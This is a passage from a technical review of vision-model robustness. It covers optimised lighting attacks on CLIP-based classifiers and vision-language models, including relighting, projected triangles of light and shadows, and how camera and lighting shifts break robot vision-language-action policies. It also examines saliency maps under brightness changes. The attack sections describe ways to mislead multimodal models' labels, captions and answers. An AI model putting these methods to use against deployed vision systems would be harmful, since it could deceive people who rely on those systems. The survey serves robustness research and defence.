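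EVA-CLIP is the largest of the four models and lost the fewest points. Size can't be the only reason for the differences, because Meta-CLIP and OpenAI CLIP have image encoders of the same size, yet one lost 17 points under random light and the other lost 26. Those two models were trained on different collections of images, which may matter as much as size.

Random settings caused an even larger share of the accuracy loss when photographs were warped instead of relit. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warped photographs as if they were printed on wrinkled cloth, with mild changes in brightness. They used the same COCO design and the same four models. Random wrinkles lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 52%, and an evolutionary search lowered it only a little further, to 43%.

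### Captions and answers

The relit photographs also misled models that write text. Liu, Ruan and colleagues showed the photographs to six such models and used GPT-4 to score how well each caption matched the photograph and whether each answer to a question was correct. Both scores are percentages.

| Model | Captions: original | Random | Optimised | Answers: original | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
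| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2 with CLIP ViT-L | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

On average, random light lowered caption scores by 6 points and answer scores by 10, while optimised light lowered them by 14 and 23. Part of the difference between the two tasks may come from the scoring, because a caption that gets one object wrong can still earn some points, while an answer is marked either right or wrong.

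The search optimised the light against OpenAI CLIP or EVA-CLIP, the two families of image encoder that supply these six models with visual features, and never used the six models themselves. The results therefore show that an encoder's errors carry over into the text these models generate, but not that the same pictures would cause errors in a model with an unrelated encoder.

### What else the relighting may change

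GPT-4o rated the pictures on a four-point scale for how natural and physically consistent they looked and how likely they were to be an attack. The originals scored 3.65, the optimised pictures between 2.11 and 2.17, and randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56. Random relighting alone therefore accounts for at least 70% of the decline. Relighting itself seems to make the pictures look unnatural, which may cause some of the errors under random light.

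The ratings are a rough measure. Random lights don't depend on the model under attack, so the four random-light scores should be almost equal, but they differ by up to 0.32.

GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of physical consistency. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) showed newer models two versions of a photograph, one with an object and its shadow mirrored so that the shadow no longer fitted the rest of the scene. GPT-5 identified the correct version 54.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing and 90.9% for people.

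Yang and colleagues found that IC-Light's two standard modes, which take a text description or a background picture as a guide, change the image's content, especially the background, as well as its lighting. They used a plain image of coloured light as the guide instead. The Illumination Transformation Attack uses a similar light map, so it should avoid the worst of these changes.

Colours are harder to preserve. *PI-Light* (2026), which presents a competing relighting method, reports that IC-Light has difficulty preserving the albedo of foreground objects. *AD-Relight* found that diffusion relighters often give a banner lying on a floor the floor's colour instead of the light that falls there. If a relighter turns a banana green by changing its albedo, it has changed the banana and not just the lighting. A relighter that changes albedo by different amounts at different points may also let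 an attacker regain some of the freedom of a pixel attack.

To separate the effect of lighting from the effect of redrawing, a control could have IC-Light redraw each photograph under light like the original's. Any drop in accuracy would then come from the redrawing. If OpenCLIP still scored close to 97%, the loss under random light would be mostly due to the light, whereas a score close to 71% would mean that redrawing caused most of the loss.

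It would also help to know whether people can still recognise the objects. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check. It tests whether models can tell if a person is visible in rendered outdoor scenes, some set at midnight. Human annotators judged whether they could make out the figure in 2,000 images, and a classifier extended their judgements to the other night images. A model doesn't lose points for missing a person whom a human viewer couldn't see either.

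### Spots, shadows and projected patterns

An attacker who controls light separately in small regions has more freedom than one who moves a few lamps. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this extra freedom with a single relighting model. They first optimised only two colours of light and the balance between them, then let every pixel of the guiding light image vary. They scored BLIP-2's captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The score fell from 1.330 for the original photographs to 1.136 with the optimised colours and to 0.868 with the free light image, a drop more than twice as large. Using both steps lowered it to 0.811.

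A projector can offer similar control over a real surface, because it lights each small region separately. In the four-point example, extra light on points 1 and 3 could raise each of their pixels by 0.059. This would raise the score by 0.118, from −0.039 to +0.079, and change the answer from "bowl" to "cup". The effect is half that of unrestricted pixel changes of the same size, because a projector can add light but not remove it. A shadow over points 2 and 4 could supply the other half, and the two together would reproduce the pixel attack exactly, which turning the lamp could not do.

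Real scenes limit this control because black paint reflects little of the projected light and, as Liu, Ruan and colleagues note, bright surroundings can overwhelm a projected pattern. Most earlier work on projectors, lasers, shadows and reflected light addressed narrower tasks, often recognizing traffic signs.

The table compares accuracy, again in percent, under four optimised lighting attacks on the 300 COCO photographs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues ran the first three. The fourth, from *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), optimises the position, size, shape and colour of a single triangle of light.

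| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots of natural light | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Relighting of the whole picture | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The optimised shadows and spots did less damage than random relighting of the whole picture, so local control is evidently not enough by itself. These shadows and spots were developed for traffic signs, which are flat and simple, and may work poorly on cluttered photographs.

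The triangle was far more effective than relighting, although it covers at most about 5% of a square image and has nine adjustable numbers, compared with 12 for the relighting attack. EVA-CLIP, which relighting had hardly affected, lost 62 points. The number of parameters clearly doesn't determine an attack's strength. The triangle has sharp edges and can take any colour, and the search can put it directly on the object, whereas the relighter produces mostly smooth shading. The triangle also lowered the six text-writing models' scores on questions by an average of 46 points, twice as much as relighting did.

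This comparison favours the triangle. Its search could test up to 10,000 settings per photograph instead of 4,000, and it had no penalty for changes in appearance. The digital triangle also appears to be a half-transparent layer of colour, which is closer to a translucent sticker than to light. Real light reaches the camera only after the surface has reflected it, so it can't darken a white wall or make a black tyre bright pink.

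Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them. Models gave wrong labels, captions and answers in some of these videos. But the attack worked less well on OpenAI CLIP than on some of the other models, although OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy of the four in the digital test. Accuracy under a digital triangle therefore does not reliably predict which model would do worst under real light.

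### Tests of newer models

These attack studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. The two 2026 studies, on triangles and wrinkles, introduced new attacks but tested them on the older models to allow comparison with the 2025 results. The accuracy figures in these attack studies are therefore weak evidence of how the models in use at the end of 2026 would perform.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports tests of a newer model, GLM-5.3 with a vision adapter, on simpler changes in brightness. Multiplying the brightness of every pixel by 1.1 made no clear difference to the model's accuracy of about 63% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures. In a smaller sample of 180 questions, tripling the brightness made no clear difference either, but multiplying it by six lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Multiplying it by 12 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points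 on the remaining questions.

At 12 times the brightness, any colour value above 21 out of 255 reaches the maximum, which leaves most photographs almost entirely white. Black lines on white paper stay visible, and exam questions contain many diagrams, so the model might tolerate less brightening in ordinary photographs. Multiplying pixel values also doesn't move shadows or change which side of an object is bright.

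*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Low contrast lowered scores by 4 to 7 points, while rotating the figure lowered them by an average of 19.4. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) includes newer models but adds grain to the images, which changes each pixel independently. At the heaviest grain, Claude Opus 5 lost about 6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol about 1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost nothing. None of these tests involved searching for the lighting under which a model does worst.

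The shadow test by Morita and colleagues is closer to physical lighting, though they asked models about the light instead of changing it to cause errors. They used 458 real scenes and tested the commercial models in June 2026. With the shadow visible, GPT-5 correctly identified whether it fell left or right 88.1% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.4%. The team then removed the shadow and asked whether it should fall left, right or toward the viewer, which a person can work out from other shadows and the shading. Accuracy was 46.4% for GPT-5 and 50.8% for Gemini, compared with 85.7% for people and 33.3% for guessing.

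A model can name an object without being able to tell where its shadow should fall, so low scores on this task don't imply that new lighting would easily make these models misidentify objects. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help with the missing shadows. Accuracy rose when a model first had an image generator draw the shadow, then used the drawing to determine the shadow's direction. Morita and colleagues conclude that image generators, which have to learn how light behaves to produce plausible pictures, contain knowledge that vision-language models lack.

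## Robot policies when the camera or the light changes

The lighting and viewpoint in a robot's camera images can change without any attacker, for example when somebody bumps a tripod or the sun moves round to another window. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "push the plate to the front of the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Engineers usually fine-tune such a model, also called a policy, on demonstrations recorded by cameras in fixed positions.

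In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenes that no longer matched those demonstrations. They started from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks on which several models succeed more than 90% of the time. Their program generated 14,000 variants, each with one of seven kinds of change, including changes to the camera and the light. Unlike the viewpoint searches on classifiers, the program did not search for the most harmful changes. Fei and colleagues then removed variants that all or most models had solved, leaving 10,030 for the public benchmark.

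### How large the changes are

The camera changes affect only the outside camera, which faces the robot from a fixed position. They come in three kinds:

- The camera moves back to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance.
- The camera moves over a sphere centred on the scene, within cones of 15° to 75°.
- The camera stays in place and turns by 2° to 10°.

The lighting changes alter the colour of the light, its direction or the strength of highlights, or switch shadows on or off.

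Fei and colleagues call their changes "modest", which fits some of them better than others. At twice the distance, an object covers a quarter as many pixels. A camera that starts 1 m from the scene and moves 75° around it ends up 1.2 m from its old position and sees the table almost from the side. If 75° is the full width of the cone, the camera moves at most half that angle, but it can still end up 64 cm away. The turns are smaller. For a camera with a 45° field of view, a turn of 2° shifts the centre of the picture by 4% of its width, and one of 10° by 21%.

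Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for each kind of camera change in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They tested π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, using only the outside camera. It succeeded on 91.1% of the original tasks, 45.7% with the camera turned, 13.2% with the camera moved over the sphere and 1.1% with the camera farther away. Even the small turns halved the success rate, and the larger movements lower the benchmark's average much further.

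Other tests also found that small camera movements can sharply reduce a policy's success rate. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on data from a single viewpoint. Its success rate fell from 65.3% to 6.3% when they moved the camera 15° around the robot. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) observed that shifting a wrist-mounted camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate.

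### Success under new cameras and new light

The table shows success rates in percent for eight of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested. The other two are variants of OpenVLA-OFT with similar results.

| Model | Original scene | Camera changed | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
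| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

A policy's score on the original scene does not reliably predict its scores under changed conditions. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by two points on the original scene and by 55 points when the camera changes.

All ten models did worse with a changed camera than with changed light. Part of that difference depends on the ranges of camera and lighting changes Fei and colleagues chose, but later tests mostly show the same pattern. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six newer models averaged 58.3% on the benchmark's camera changes and 95.4% on its lighting changes.

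*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares matched pairs of simulated household tasks, one with the original scene and one with a change. The policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded on 59 of 80 original tasks, 57 under the strongest lighting change, and 44 and 48 under the two stronger camera turns. Under that lighting change, 10 successes became failures and 8 failures became successes. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, and counting only the new failures would make the lighting change look more harmful than it was.

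A policy can also score well overall but handle camera changes poorly. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen models overall on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded on only 9.8% of the camera variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but 60.9% for camera changes.

### Why the robot reaches for the wrong place

Li and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between two coordinate systems. The picture shows where things are relative to the camera, but most policies express movements relative to the robot's base. The conversion between the two depends on where the camera is. If the camera never moves during training, a policy can learn a fixed conversion without learning that it changes with the camera's position.

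Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, and a cup stands 10 cm from the robot's gripper, to the right in the picture. In training, "right in the picture" always corresponded to "forward" for the robot, so the policy moves the gripper 10 cm forward and reaches the cup. If somebody turns the camera by 15° about its line of sight, the direction from the gripper to the cup in the picture changes by 15°, so the gripper moves 15° off course and stops 2.6 cm from the cup. With a turn of 75°, it would stop 12 cm away, farther from the cup than it started.

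The robot takes new pictures as it moves, which should let it correct small errors. If a policy steered only by the offset between the gripper and the cup, each movement with the camera turned 15° would still remove about three quarters of the remaining distance, and the gripper would soon reach the cup. Because π0's performance collapsed at 15°, it had probably learned something more rigid, such as a fixed destination for each place in the picture.

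Two other experiments by Fei and colleagues support this explanation. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success. When the instruction named a different object, the models usually carried out the original task anyway. For example, when told to pick up the butter, OpenVLA-OFT picked up the alphabet soup, as it had been trained to do.

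Changing the light doesn't move objects in the image, so a fixed conversion still works as long as the network can find the object. But Fei and colleagues show cases in which a lamp in a new position cast shadows and the robot misjudged where the target was.

The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) has the opposite weakness. Without training on either, it succeeded on 77.2% of the camera variants but only 53.5% of the lighting variants. *Leap-VLA* attributes this to the policy relying on geometry and motion but overfitting to the colours and brightness of its training images. So how well a network handles new lighting depends on what it has learned, even though lighting doesn't change the geometry.

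### What a real camera does to the light

LIBERO-Plus changes the light in a simulator, where the change directly affects the brightness of the image. A real camera may first compensate for the change. Cowling (2026) trained four policies to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost robot arm, then ran each ten times in normal light and ten times in light 11.5 times dimmer (*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*). The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light.

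The images were only slightly darker on average, by 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked, so we don't know how well the policies themselves tolerate dark images. There were also so few runs that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19.

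Matching the room's light to the training conditions didn't guarantee that the camera's images would match the training images. In normal light, at about the level used for the demonstrations, the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images, but in dim light their colours matched closely.

A camera's automatic exposure can compensate for a weaker lamp, but not for a shadow that has moved. Changes in brightness may therefore cause a robot with an ordinary camera less trouble than they do in simulation, while changes in the light's direction and in shadows could matter as much as they do in the simulator.

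### What the wrist camera contributes

OpenVLA-OFT uses two cameras, one outside the robot and one on its wrist. Without the wrist camera, its success rate was 43 percentage points lower under camera changes and 18 points lower under lighting changes, but only 2 points lower on the original scene.

Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to find out how much the wrist view contributes. Success fell almost to zero when both views were black, but three models still succeeded on 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks when only the outside view was black. The wrist camera moves with the gripper and shows both the gripper and the object from close up, so the object's position in the image indicates which way the gripper has to move, wherever the outside camera is.

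Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist view also explains the resistance to new lighting, because lighting changes mainly affect the outside view. The test with black frames shows that the wrist view contains much of the necessary information, but not that its images change less when the lamp moves. Applying the lighting change to one camera at a time would separate these two effects.

The advantage under camera changes comes partly from the benchmark's design, which keeps the wrist camera in its training position. Heo and colleagues moved each camera in turn on LIBERO's longest tasks. The success rate of π0.5 fell to 49.0% when they moved the outside camera and to 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. A policy with a wrist view is less affected by changes to the outside camera partly because it depends on the wrist camera.

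That dependence can itself cause errors. In *CoRe-VLA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the outside camera of a real robot by up to 1.6 m without changing the wrist camera. At the largest shift, π0.5 succeeded in 13.3% of trials. In 76.7%, it handled objects competently but did the wrong thing for the situation. In one task, the robot had to open a basket's lid and then put a tape measure inside. It picked up the tape measure, which the wrist camera could see, while the lid was still closed.

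### When the camera and the light change together

In a real building, the camera and the light may both differ from training. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each combination. The policy succeeded on 82.1% of trials with new light, 57.3% with a new camera position and 39.65% with both.

If the two changes acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by a fixed factor. Taking 97.1% as the rate for the original scene, the expected rate with both changes is

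97.1% × (82.1 ÷ 97.1) × (57.3 ÷ 97.1) ≈ 48.4%

The measured rate is almost 9 points lower.

Fei and colleagues express this shortfall as a covariance, which they call the compositionality gap. Imagine collecting the successful trials from four equally large experiments: no change, new light, new camera, and both. The gap is

gap = share of successes with both changes − (share with new light × share with new camera)

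The shares with new light and with new camera each include the trials with both. A gap of zero means that the changes act independently, and a negative gap means that together they do more harm than their separate effects predict. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₁₂ are the success rates with no change, new light, new camera and both, the formula simplifies to

gap = (s₀ × s₁₂ − s₁ × s₂) ÷ (s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²

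This gives about −0.011 for light and camera. The number looks small because it is divided by the squared sum, but it corresponds to the 9 missing points.

The gap was negative for all 15 pairs among six kinds of change, and 12 of the 15 gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level. The other three paired a change of light with a new layout, a new background or a new starting pose for the arm.

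Fei and colleagues suggest that the network's internal features mix the different kinds of change together. A simpler possibility is that the errors from each change add up. Suppose a grasp works if the gripper is within 2 cm of the right place, and new light and a new camera position each add an error of 1.5 cm in the same direction. The robot succeeds under either change alone but fails under both, because the total error is 3 cm. Measuring the gripper's position error under each change alone and under both together would help distinguish these explanations.

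### Remedies for a moved camera

The most direct remedy is to train on more viewpoints. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes, and its success rate on the camera variants rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5° on the sphere, so this result gives little evidence about viewpoints far from any in training.

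Several papers from 2026 use other methods. Heo and colleagues and Pan and colleagues convert each new picture to the training camera's viewpoint before passing it to the policy. Huang and colleagues train the policy to choose the same action from different views. Li and colleagues have the network estimate the camera's pose. *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses known camera poses during training to teach the network movements relative to each camera. The table shows success rates in percent for versions of π0 or π0.5.

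| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering (Heo and colleagues) | Outside camera moved, simulation | 69.9 | 94.5 |
| Re-rendering (Heo and colleagues) | Wrist camera moved, long simulated tasks | 28.6 | 88.6 |
| Re-rendering with depth (Pan and colleagues) | LIBERO-Plus camera variants | 72.0 | 89.1 |
| Re-rendering with depth (Pan and colleagues) | Camera moved 1.6 m, real robot | 13.3 | 83.3 |
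| Equal actions (Huang and colleagues) | LIBERO-Plus camera variants, no wrist view | 79.8 | 87.2 |
| Equal actions (Huang and colleagues) | New camera positions, real robot | 53.3 | 74.4 |
| Estimated camera (Li and colleagues) | New viewpoints, simulation | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Estimated camera (Li and colleagues) | Camera moved 15°, real robot | 16.0 | 29.3 |
| Movements relative to each camera (Liu, Zhai and colleagues) | LIBERO-Plus camera variants | 66.2 | 75.4 |

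The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, cameras and training data differ. Even on the same LIBERO-Plus variants, the starting rates range from 66.2% to 79.8%.

Heo and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and re-render its input images. Their network takes pictures from the current cameras, along with the cameras' positions and directions, and predicts what the training cameras would have seen. The conversion has to account for depth. On the long tasks, a homography that treated the scene as a flat tabletop lowered success from 49.0% to 31.7%, because the objects stand above the table and the camera had moved. Using the simulator's exact depth values raised success to 81.1%, and the view-predicting network raised it to 88.6%.

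This method requires knowing where the cameras are, and it adds about 37 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card. For the simulated tests, Heo and colleagues had to fine-tune the view-predicting network on pictures of 491 simulated scenes. Without fine-tuning, the success rate on the long tasks was 33.2%, lower than with no conversion. On a real robot, the network worked without fine-tuning.

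Pan and colleagues use a depth camera instead. Their program places each pixel at its measured distance, redraws the points from the training viewpoint, and repairs the blurred colours and textures with a small network. Training needs no pictures from additional viewpoints, but each decision takes 478 milliseconds instead of 244. To offset the delay, the robot keeps moving while it computes the next decision. The conversion also lowers success from 96.7% to 93.3% when the camera hasn't moved. Neither form of re-rendering can reliably recover surfaces hidden from the new camera.

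**Equal actions across views.** Huang and colleagues rendered the same moment of a demonstration from two cameras and trained the policy on both pictures. Their training loss has two parts:

loss = error against the demonstrated action + λ × (difference between the two views' predictions)²

Most of the improvement came from the additional viewpoints. Training from a single fixed camera gave a success rate of 16.8% on the camera variants. Training on the paired pictures raised it to 79.8% without the second part of the loss and 87.2% with it. When Huang and colleagues compared predictions from different moments instead, success fell to 25.8%, so the benefit depends on the two pictures showing the same situation.

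The trained policy needs no extra equipment or computation, but the training used 338,575 pairs of pictures. On a real robot, collecting such pairs requires several cameras that record at the same instant. When the training pairs covered only part of the range of viewpoints, the method improved results at new distances and sideways angles but made them worse at a new camera height.

**Estimating the camera.** The network of Li and colleagues predicts a movement relative to the camera and, separately, the camera's pose relative to the robot. A fixed calculation then combines them:

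movement for the robot = R × movement relative to the camera

R is the estimated rotation between the camera and the robot's base. The camera's position doesn't appear because a movement is the difference between two points, and shifting both points by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. When the real camera was moved by 15°, the estimated position was wrong by 27 cm, which had no effect on the movement. The estimated rotation was wrong by 9.4°.

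Estimating the camera's pose takes about one millisecond, and nobody has to measure the pose once the robot is in use, but training requires known poses and demonstrations from several viewpoints. In simulation, giving the policy the true pose instead of the estimate raised success only from 51.4% to 52.3%, so errors in the estimate caused few of the remaining failures.

But the method raised success about as much at the viewpoints used for training, from 36.5% to 54.4%, as at new ones. On the real robot, moving the camera by 15° lowered success by 47 percentage points without the method and by 50 with it. The method seems to help a policy learn from several cameras at once more than it helps with a camera that has moved.

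On the LIBERO-Plus camera variants, re-rendering scored 89.1%, and two methods that fine-tune the policy scored higher. Fei and colleagues' additional viewpoints reached 92.8%, and Pan and colleagues list Anchor-Align at 96.3%. Re-rendering has the advantage of working with an already trained policy, as long as the cameras' positions are known. Training for equal actions suits a robot whose camera people may move without measuring its new position. These tests changed the camera but not the light, and the negative gap for camera and light together suggests that success could be lower in a room where both have changed.

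## Heat maps when the whole image gets brighter

When a robot or an image classifier fails under a new lamp, an engineer may look at a heat map to find out why. The map scores each pixel separately, but the lamp changed nearly all of them together. In such a case, the scores depend on the formula used to compute the map.

### Three formulas

The simplest heat map shows the pixel gradient, ∂S/∂Iᵢ, where S is the network's score and Iᵢ the brightness of pixel i. Another common map multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness:

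gradient × input = Iᵢ × ∂S/∂Iᵢ

Both maps use the slope at the image itself, which can mislead where the score levels off. Suppose a score equals the brightness of a pixel up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5. At a brightness of 0.8 the slope is zero, so both maps give the pixel a value of zero, even though blackening it would take away the whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the image with a reference image R, which is often plain black:

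integrated gradients = (Iᵢ − Rᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂Iᵢ on the way from R to I

A program fades from the reference image to the real one in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. In the example, the slope is 1 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then 0 until it reaches 0.8. The average slope is 0.625. Multiplying it by the brightness change of 0.8 gives the pixel a value of 0.5, which is the full score. Over a whole image, the values add up to the difference between the network's scores for I and R, a property known as completeness.

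The four-point network has weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the gradient map gives all four pixels values of the same size. With the light at 0°, gradient × input gives +0.800, −0.693, +0.200 and −0.346. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives the same four values, because this network's gradient is the same for every input.

### Two networks that always agree

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested these maps with a change that doesn't affect a network's predictions. They argued that such a change shouldn't affect a reliable map either, a requirement they call input invariance.

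A neuron in a network's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w · I + b

If somebody adds the same fixed image m to every input, the sum grows by w · m. This extra amount is the same for every photograph, so a new bias of b − w · m cancels it:

w · (I + m) + (b − w · m) = w · I + b

With every first-layer bias adjusted this way, the later layers receive exactly the same numbers as before. The original and adjusted networks therefore make the same predictions. Their gradients are also the same, because the weights haven't changed.

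Kindermans and colleagues used a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, which recognised handwritten digits (MNIST) with 98.3% accuracy. The original network received pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. An adjusted network received the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every value, so black was −1 and white was 0.

The four-point network shows how this affects gradient × input. Its weights add up to zero, so the bias doesn't have to change.

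| Point | Weight | Pixel, scale 0 to 1 | Gradient × input | Pixel, scale −1 to 0 | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.800 | +0.800 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.693 | −0.693 | −0.307 | +0.307 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.200 | +0.200 | −0.800 | −0.800 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.346 | −0.346 | −0.654 | +0.654 |
| Sum | | | −0.039 | | −0.039 |

The picture, the score and the answer "bowl" are all the same, but every sign in the map has flipped. Point 1 has the largest value on one scale and the smallest on the other.

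The next table shows which maps changed in the experiment with digits and in a later test where the added image m was a checkerboard. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. PatternAttribution is a related method that bases its reference point on how inputs and outputs vary together in the data.

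| Method | 1 subtracted everywhere | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Same map | Different |
| LRP | Different | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

The entry for the gradient under the checkerboard follows from the derivation. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's heat maps over many noisy copies of an image, passed whenever that method passed and failed otherwise.

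The two rows for integrated gradients differ only in the reference image. An image of zeros is black on the scale from 0 to 1 but white on the scale from −1 to 0. The program therefore compared the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other, so a difference between the heat maps is to be expected. A reference image filled with the darkest value in the data is black on both scales, so I − R stays the same and the maps match.

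That fix fails for the checkerboard because the reference image is still uniform, so the pattern remains in I − R and appears in the map. Adding the checkerboard to the reference image would remove the pattern, but only somebody who knew about it would think to do that.

Kindermans and colleagues then chose the added image to produce a map of their own design. For one particular digit, they set

m = desired map ÷ gradient − I

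Gradient × input for the shifted picture is then the gradient times (I + m), which equals the desired map. The desired map was a drawing of a cat, and the shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The maps from gradient × input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients showed the cat as the supposed reason for recognising a digit. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

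This is impractical as an attack, because somebody would have to alter the network's biases and add the same pattern to every input, and a person looking at the map would notice the cat. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where a planted pattern would be harder to spot. The experiment is more useful as a test of the formulas, though it covers only constructed shifts of small pictures of digits.

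### From a constant shift to a stronger lamp

Real changes in light multiply pixel values. A lamp that becomes twice as strong raises one pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0.4 to 0.8, so the added amounts depend on the photograph and no fixed bias can cancel them. Halving all the first-layer weights cancels the doubling, since (w/2) · 2I = w · I.

With this pair of networks, some of the results reverse, so a method that fails for an added constant may work for brighter light. Gradient × input gives the same map for both networks, because each pixel value has doubled and each slope has halved. So does integrated gradients with a reference of zeros. The plain gradient is half as large everywhere, but the difference is invisible on a map whose colours run from its own smallest value to its largest.

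When the lamp turns, no such adjustment works. The 10° turn multiplies the values of the four pixels by about 0.98, 1.09, 1.29 and 0.88. These factors depend on the surface normals, so they would differ in another scene.

Gradient × input also has a direct physical meaning for the lamp's strength. If the lamp becomes 1% stronger, a matte pixel becomes 1% brighter, so its response to a proportional change in strength is its own brightness. The chain rule then gives

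effect of a stronger lamp on the score = Σᵢ Iᵢ × ∂S/∂Iᵢ

which is the sum of the gradient × input map. For the four-point network the sum is −0.039, so a lamp that is 10% stronger changes the score by about −0.004. This holds as long as no pixel reaches the top of the camera's range.

So if a network ignores overall brightness completely, its gradient × input map must add up to zero, however high the score. Many modern networks come close to this internally because their normalisation layers divide a group of numbers by its spread, which removes the group's overall scale. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that such layers can make an LRP map add up to exactly zero without any visible sign, since the map still has a brightest spot and may still highlight the object.

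Their method treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant, which brings the heat map's total back toward the score. But a stronger lamp would change the divisor too, so the repaired map's total no longer gives the effect of brightening the scene.

### Brighter photographs and trained networks

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, imitated real brightening more closely, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They stored each photograph as hue, lightness and saturation, then adjusted the lightness to make the whole picture darker or brighter. Average lightness was about 0.33 in dark pictures, 0.5 in normal ones and 0.67 in bright ones.

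One group of networks trained only on normal pictures. A second trained on dark and bright versions of both classes in equal numbers. In the third group's training pictures, half of the animals were dark and half of the vehicles were bright, so lightness was a clue to the class. The third group clearly used this clue. The chance that one of its networks scored a random vehicle picture as more vehicle-like than a random animal picture was 96.8% on test pictures with the same clue and 64.3% on pictures where lightness carried no information. Guessing would give 50%.

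A useful heat map should give the lightness channel more importance in the networks that relied on it. But for four of the five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, the channel's share of the importance was higher in bright test pictures and lower in dark ones, and the networks' training made no notable difference. The exception was Deconvolution, which traces a network's activity back to the patterns that stimulate it.

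Arithmetic can explain much of this for methods that multiply by the input. If the slopes stayed the same, doubling the average lightness from 0.33 to 0.67 would double the lightness channel's contributions, whatever the network had learned.

Another experiment by Clark and colleagues supports this explanation. They added a translucent white watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a clue, and others with it on half of each. Across the two groups, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while whether it had been a clue in training explained 2% to 3%.

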